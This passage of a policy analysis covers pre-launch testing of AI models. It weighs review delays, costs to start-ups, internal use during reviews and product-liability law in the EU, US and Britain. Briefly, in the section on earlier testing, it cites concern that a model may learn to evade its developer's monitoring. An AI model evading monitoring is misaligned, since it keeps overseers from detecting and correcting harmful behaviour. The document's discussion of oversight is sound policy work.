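The two studies cover largely the same devices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. A company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways. Nearly all the devices Lee and colleagues examined had gone through the same pathway, so the study compares the evidence behind them more than the length of their reviews. It gives some support to requiring realistic tests before launch, but very little to making companies wait longer after testing.

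General-purpose models differ from these devices in ways that limit the comparison. About three-quarters of the devices in Ren's study are for radiology, where a doctor can often check the software's answer against later scans. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, few of which have a recorded correct answer. The 510(k) test of equivalence also makes little sense for a model whose main selling point is that it can do more than its predecessors. The recall figures also don't cover deliberate misuse by criminals, which is one of the main dangers of a frontier model.

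### Small firms

A large developer can keep selling its previous model during a review, while a start-up may have nothing else to sell. Suppose the six-person company with the biology model has €960,000 and spends €80,000 a month. It would spend a twelfth of its money during a 30-day review, and more than two-fifths during a wait as long as the average 510(k) clearance. The bank BTIG has similarly argued that time to approval matters more to small medical device companies because it determines how long their capital has to last.

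A survey for ACT | The App Association, a trade group, estimated that delayed AI launches cost technology start-ups in the EU and Britain an average of €94,000 to €322,000 each per year. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reports that the estimate attributes this cost to rules that apply before launch. But when the group commissioned the survey in February 2026, Britain had no AI testing law and the EU's high-risk duties had not started. The figures must therefore depend largely on other laws or on what companies expected, so they are weak evidence of what an actual review costs.

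Delays can also add up along the supply chain. If the hiring product's vendor gets a new model only after a 30-day review and then needs 20 days for its own bias tests, employers will get the improved product 50 days after the developer finishes the model. The vendor could run its tests during the review if the developer gave it early access, but developers usually offer that to their largest customers first.

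An exemption from review does not always help small companies. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the voluntary American framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Developers of these models can launch without waiting, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Offering a review to any developer that wants one would reduce this disadvantage, but it would also lengthen the queue.

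### The order of national launches

If several countries required a review, the delay to a worldwide launch would depend heavily on whether the reviews ran at the same time. Suppose the United States and Britain each took 30 days and the EU took 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. The delay would be 30 days if the reviews ran at the same time and about 88 if they ran one after another. Few developers would wait 88 days to launch everywhere at once. They would launch first in the country that finished its review first, which would probably be the United States for most frontier models.

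In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, but Anthropic left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

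A British law that made launch depend on an AISI test could delay access for British customers even if AISI worked quickly, because AISI might receive the model only on the day Americans could buy it. Britain could save time by accepting American test results for some risks, but its decision would then depend on a foreign government. That government's testers may also be losing some of their independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, are reporting informally to the White House.

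### Longer use inside the company

A law that covers only public release gives a developer a reason to use a model internally for longer. During a 30-day review, its engineers could have the model write code, run experiments and help train a successor. The developer would lose a month's sales but gain a month's research lead over outsiders. If the model is dangerous when it acts on its own, the review would also extend the time the company uses it without the public knowing.

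The White House framework reportedly tries to prevent this. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and limit its own employees' use. These requirements would remove most of the advantage of waiting, but they would make the review more expensive, since the company could neither sell its best model nor make full use of it.

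Anthropic recently accepted a similar delay voluntarily. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its newest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it while researchers improved its safeguards. He said the delay could be longer if they had not made enough progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. The company can evidently wait longer than 30 days, though a delay that it chose and can end is easier to plan for than one a regulator imposes.

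A complete ban on internal use during a review would also remove a source of safety evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had discovered incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol by monitoring its internal use of the model. Limited use under close supervision would preserve some of this evidence.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Some critics of slow reviews want approval to be automatic after a deadline. In the United States, a company can already begin a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The FDA's targets for medical devices are weaker. It aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time the maker spends answering questions. If a decision takes more than 100 such days, the maker gets written feedback and a meeting, as Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* explains, but the device still has no clearance.

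Automatic approval makes launch dates predictable, but it lets products launch without full testing when the regulator is short of staff. In the example with 96 models a year and six teams, the regulator could review only 73, so 23 would launch without a full review. The regulator might also rush reviews to meet its deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. Automatic approval is easiest to defend for products whose faults a regulator can correct after launch, such as the hiring product, and hardest to defend for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities.

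Testing during development could save time without this risk. If evaluators complete 20 days of a 30-day review before the final version is ready, the launch is delayed by only ten days. For GPT-5, METR received a first version four weeks before release and gave OpenAI preliminary results six days before release. However, early results may not apply to the finished model, and the American framework reportedly calls for versions as close to launch as possible. Evaluators could therefore prepare their tests on an early version and repeat the most important ones on the final version.

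Earlier testing also addresses harm during training and internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, now considers this a more important concern than public release. METR says an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring.

Regular inspections would separate testing from launch dates. In a trial that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If a regulator inspected each of the six developers in the invented example every three months, it would carry out 24 inspections a year, however many models they released. At 30 days each, four teams would be busy about half the time, and the regulator could spread the work evenly. But a developer could finish training a dangerous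 model the day after an inspection and release it before the next one, so developers would still have to report any large increase in capability.

Staged release shortens the wait for some customers by letting them use a model while tests continue. OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before the public. Early access also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors, and that advantage is considerable if the average model leads for only 41 days. A regulator could reduce the advantage by choosing early users for their role in defending hospitals, power stations and other essential services, and by reserving some places for small firms.

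## Effects on liability

Compulsory tests and withdrawal orders would also affect who pays when an AI product harms someone, even if the law that creates them doesn't mention compensation. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the damage it causes, however careful the maker was. A regulatory fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, and the money normally goes to the state, so the people harmed may receive nothing.

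Test records can help an injured person with either kind of claim. If a developer's own test reveals a fault and the developer launches anyway, the result shows that it knew of the danger. Law360's *UK Human Rights Plans Could Bolster Claims With Paper Trail* reports lawyers' warning that British plans to make large companies tackle human rights abuses could similarly leave a record of what each company knew and how it responded. The risk of creating such a record gives developers some reason not to look for faults, though a legal duty to test would largely remove that choice.

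### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states must write it into national law by then. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although software probably moves to the new ones if its maker substantially modifies it after that date.

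Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or the developer's servers, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. The start-up with the biology model might therefore owe nothing if it published the model purely as research, but a company that built it into a commercial product would be liable for the model's defects.

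The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not solely for professional use, and the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not count by themselves, so a nurse whom the hiring product ranks unfairly would normally have no claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over discrimination in recruitment, but later withdrew the proposal.

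### When a breach of safety rules proves a defect

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 10(2)(b), however, the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Suppose software that looks for strokes in brain scans misses one, and the patient shows that its developer skipped legally required accuracy tests. The developer would then have to prove that the software was not defective. If the developer had merely forgotten to register the software in an EU database, the presumption would not apply, because registration does not prevent missed strokes.

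The presumption also applies only when the requirement is mandatory, so a developer does not trigger it by breaking one of its Seoul commitments or refusing a test it had agreed to with AISI. If the EU made the same promise a legal safety requirement, injured people would have a stronger case in court without any change to liability law. Claimants cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties until those duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

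Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the court can make the developer disclose relevant documents, which could include test results, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If proving the case is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the court must presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption.

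According to the recitals, the introductory notes to the directive, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could matter a great deal for software because every copy of a version is identical. Once one patient wins a case, others harmed by the same version may not need to prove the defect again.

### Recalls, orders and later updates

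Article 7 requires courts to take account of any recall or other safety intervention, whether an authority ordered it or the company chose it. But according to the recitals, such an intervention should not by itself create a presumption of defect. This limit is sensible because a company might hesitate to recall a dangerous product if it feared losing every later lawsuit.

The findings behind a withdrawal order can help a claimant more than the order itself. If an authority withdraws the brain-scan software because it breaks the AI Act, a patient may be able to use the authority's findings to prove the breach and so obtain the presumption. If the authority acts under Article 82 of the Act, because the software meets every requirement but is still dangerous, there is no breach for the patient to rely on. An order like the one against Fable 5 in June, which contained no technical findings,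 would help a claimant even less.

The new directive is stricter about changes after sale. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within the maker's control. If an update makes the stroke software miss more cases in its third year, the developer is liable. It is not responsible for the lack of an update if it supplied one and the hospital failed to install it.

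Releasing a better version does not by itself show that the previous one was defective, so a developer can correct a fault without admitting liability. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, but a substantial modification restarts the period.

### Whether passing a test should protect the developer

EU law gives a developer little protection for passing a test. Under Article 11(1)(d), compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. A clean result from one assessor would help prove this, but a competitor's better test could defeat the argument.

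Developers have a reasonable case for more protection from liability. A regulator's specialists may spend a month deciding that a product is safe enough, and a jury with no technical training may then decide that it was not. Another jury could reach the opposite conclusion about the same product. If passing a test gave companies some certainty about their liability, more of them would volunteer for tests. But tests miss faults, and if the law bars claims over products that passed, the injured person bears the loss. The developer would also have less reason to make its product safer than the test requires.

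The US Supreme Court has considered this problem in three cases about medical products. Injury claims in the US mostly depend on state law, so a federal law can preempt them. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued the maker of a pacemaker that had failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) procedure, which then took the agency an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had checked mainly that the pacemaker was equivalent to older ones and had not set specific requirements for its design.

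In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The device had premarket approval, and its maker could not change the design without the FDA's permission. The US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred the claims for negligence and strict liability. Patients can still sue if a maker breaks the FDA's requirements.

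A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a claim over an approved medicine. Diana Levine had lost her right hand and forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug and its warnings, but Congress had passed no similar preemption clause for medicines, and the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency's approval.

These results depended partly on the wording of the law and on the maker's freedom to make its product safer. The strictness of the review does not fully explain them, since the FDA examines new medicines at least as thoroughly as high-risk devices. An AI developer can usually change its product within hours and without permission, which makes it more like the drug company than the catheter maker. Immunity like that in *Riegel* would be easier to defend if a regulator had examined the exact version of the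 system in depth and then controlled every change to it.

A more limited rule would let courts treat a passed test as evidence of reasonable care. The protection could cover only the version and the risk that the testers examined, and a developer that withheld information from them would lose it. The hiring product's vendor could then cite a passed age-bias test if an older applicant sued, but not if a disabled applicant did.

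### Duties and immunities in American bills

None of the current federal AI proposals clearly offers the thorough product approval that justified preempting state claims in *Riegel*. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would assess how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but the government would not approve each model. States could still apply general laws, which would normally include negligence, but a developer might argue that the bill preempts a verdict based on poor auditing because such a verdict amounts to a state audit requirement.

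The draft bill that Senate leaders are negotiating would create a duty of care aimed at catastrophic risks, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care ordinarily lets an injured person claim compensation from someone who was careless, but a duty in a federal statute may be enforceable only by the government. It was also unclear in mid-September whether the draft's override of state AI laws would cover injury claims. If only the government could enforce the new duty and federal law blocked state claims, injured people would be worse off than they are now.

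Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would give developers immunity from many civil claims over errors in products that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use for clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical documents about their models and keep them up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. A doctor who reads the documents may well be able to judge when to trust a product, and doctors already carry insurance. But the developer would not have to pass any test, so it could get protection similar to the catheter maker's after far less scrutiny.

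According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, a bipartisan group of other senators called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. They argued that companies would then do more to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

American courts also disagree about whether digital technologies are products, and have classified the same online gambling app as a product in one state but not in another, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc adds that the usual test for a defect suits an object with a fixed condition better than an AI product whose behavior varies. If a court decides that software is not a product, the injured person generally has to prove negligence, which makes the developer's test records more important.

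### British law and its proposed reforms

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for personal injury and some damage to private property. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group with government backing, considers that the Act generally applies to AI only as part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car, and not to software that a company supplies separately or as an online service. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the Taskforce's legal statement. The Act's compliance defence is similar to the EU's.

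Most people harmed by AI software therefore have to rely on a contract or on negligence. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to notice and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe this duty for uses it could not foresee. Compulsory testing would weaken the defence that a use was unforeseeable, because a developer that has measured how well its model breaks into networks can hardly claim it could not foresee someone using it to do so.

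The Taskforce considers it possible, but rare, for a developer to be liable for creating a "source of danger" that someone else misuses. It compares the developer with a knife maker, who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread harm. The law firm was also surprised by the suggestion that sending out safety updates may make a developer more likely to owe a duty of care. It concluded that the risks of not updating would probably outweigh this disincentive to update.

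Several companies may contribute to one harm. The Taskforce's final statement gives the example of two waste plants, one run by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river. Together the discharges raise pollution above the harmful level, which neither would have done alone. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* explains that a court may hold each responsible for contributing to the damage.

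The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, opened a consultation on the 1987 Act on 8 October 2026. It provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products and to compensate people for lost data. Courts could presume a defect where the evidence presents exceptional difficulties, and the existing defences would remain, with updates for digital products. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law. For at least a year, therefore, a patient injured by stand-alone software will probably have a weaker claim in Britain than in the EU.

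Two other government projects could change the law on liability. Sheridan (2026) argues in *Tightening the net* that proposals from the product safety regulator could give people harmed by unsafe products a new strict-liability claim under section 41 of the 1987 Act. In the October budget, the government also promised a 2027 consultation on who should pay for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, and strict product liability does not cover most business losses of that kind.

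Narayan, the AI minister, sees less need for special rules. He told a parliamentary committee that existing laws do not distinguish between AI and other statistical methods when they assign liability (UK Parliament). This is true of the Equality Act, which makes an employer responsible for its hiring decisions whatever tools it uses. It is less true of the 1987 Act, where a claim can depend on whether the faulty software came inside a machine.

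### How developers pass liability to deployers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, and wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

Liability usually shifts through contracts. A large developer can offer its model on standard terms that exclude or cap its liability, and a small vendor has to accept them or find another model. The vendor's customers may be large enough to refuse similar terms. A&O Shearman describes such vendors as a "squeezed middle", because they may have to pay their customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer. An NHS trust at the end of the chain could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. It would then have to ask a court to make the tool's developer contribute.

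The EU's new directive addresses only part of this problem. An injured person can claim the full amount from the maker of the product or the maker of a defective component, and no contract can limit that right. But companies can still decide by contract which of them ultimately pays. A small software company can get the manufacturer it supplies to agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from it.

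A testing duty on developers would help deployers indirectly. If a developer had to tell vendors about the weaknesses it found in its model, it would have more difficulty blaming them for using the model badly. But a vendor that ignored a clear warning would have a weaker claim for reimbursement.

### A hiring tool that stays in use after withdrawal

Suppose that in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a private hospital in Spain has been using the hiring product for six months. The product passed its vendor's own assessment, but the Spanish authority finds that it ranks older nurses unfairly and orders the vendor to withdraw it. The hospital keeps using it for another month.

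Each month, the product wrongly keeps 30 older nurses off the shortlist, and each of them could win €4,000. The vendor has promised to reimburse the hospital for up to €500,000 of discrimination claims, except those that arise after a warning to stop. If every nurse claimed, these invented figures would give:

| | Six months before the order | Month after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses affected | 180 | 30 |
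| Compensation | €720,000 | €120,000 |
| Vendor reimburses | €500,000 | Nothing |
| Hospital bears | €220,000 | €120,000 |

The final month accounts for a seventh of the affected nurses but more than a third of the hospital's cost.

Even before the withdrawal order, the hospital is liable under equality law, which does not require an intention to discriminate. The product's clean assessment may show that the hospital chose it carefully, but does not excuse the result. The order only stops new supply, but Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system once it has reason to think that the system endangers people's rights. The hospital could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it keeps using the system.

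No authority in Britain could yet make such an order, but a formal warning from the equality regulator could have a similar effect on a claim. An employment tribunal has to consider other remedies before it awards compensation for unintentional indirect discrimination, and an employer that ignored the warning would find it harder to argue that the discrimination was unintentional.

Before the order, the vendor mainly owes the €500,000 under its contract. It could also be fined if it skipped required tests. For a small company, the fine is capped at the lower of the two limits, which is $600,000 for annual revenue of $20 million. After the order, the vendor has to inform its customers. If the product runs on the vendor's own servers, it could also turn off the rankings for nurses. Leaving them on for a month could expose the vendor to further claims, depending on national law. A clear warning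 and a corrected version would shift most of the later cost to the hospital.

The order changes little for the company that trained the underlying model, unless the bias came from the model and the company knew about it. Even then, the company's contract with the vendor probably caps what it owes.

By contrast, a patient injured by the brain-scan software in the final month could still claim full compensation from its developer, because a hospital's mistake does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The developer could try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but its full liability to patients would give it a strong reason to disable every copy as soon as it learned of the fault.

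### How insurers have responded

Many insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A few months earlier, several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies. They are cautious partly because thousands of products may use the same model. Insurers can usually absorb one hospital's claims, but a faulty model could produce simultaneous claims from every hospital that uses it.

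Some insurers sell cover that depends on testing. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to insure companies against AI products that perform worse than they did in an initial assessment. The policy could pay out if a chatbot that first answered 95% of questions correctly later answered only 85% correctly. Compulsory tests would give insurers more results to use in setting prices, though they would learn little about the risk of age discrimination from a test of cyberattack skills.

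AI is also changing how insurers judge the risks of covering architects, according to Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance*. Clearer law could make insurers more willing to offer cover, because they could better predict which claims would succeed.

Insurance would be least useful in the hospital's final month. Policies commonly exclude losses that a customer knowingly causes, and in many countries insurers cannot cover regulatory fines. A small vendor without insurance might go bankrupt before paying anyone. The EU's directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate injured people when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.
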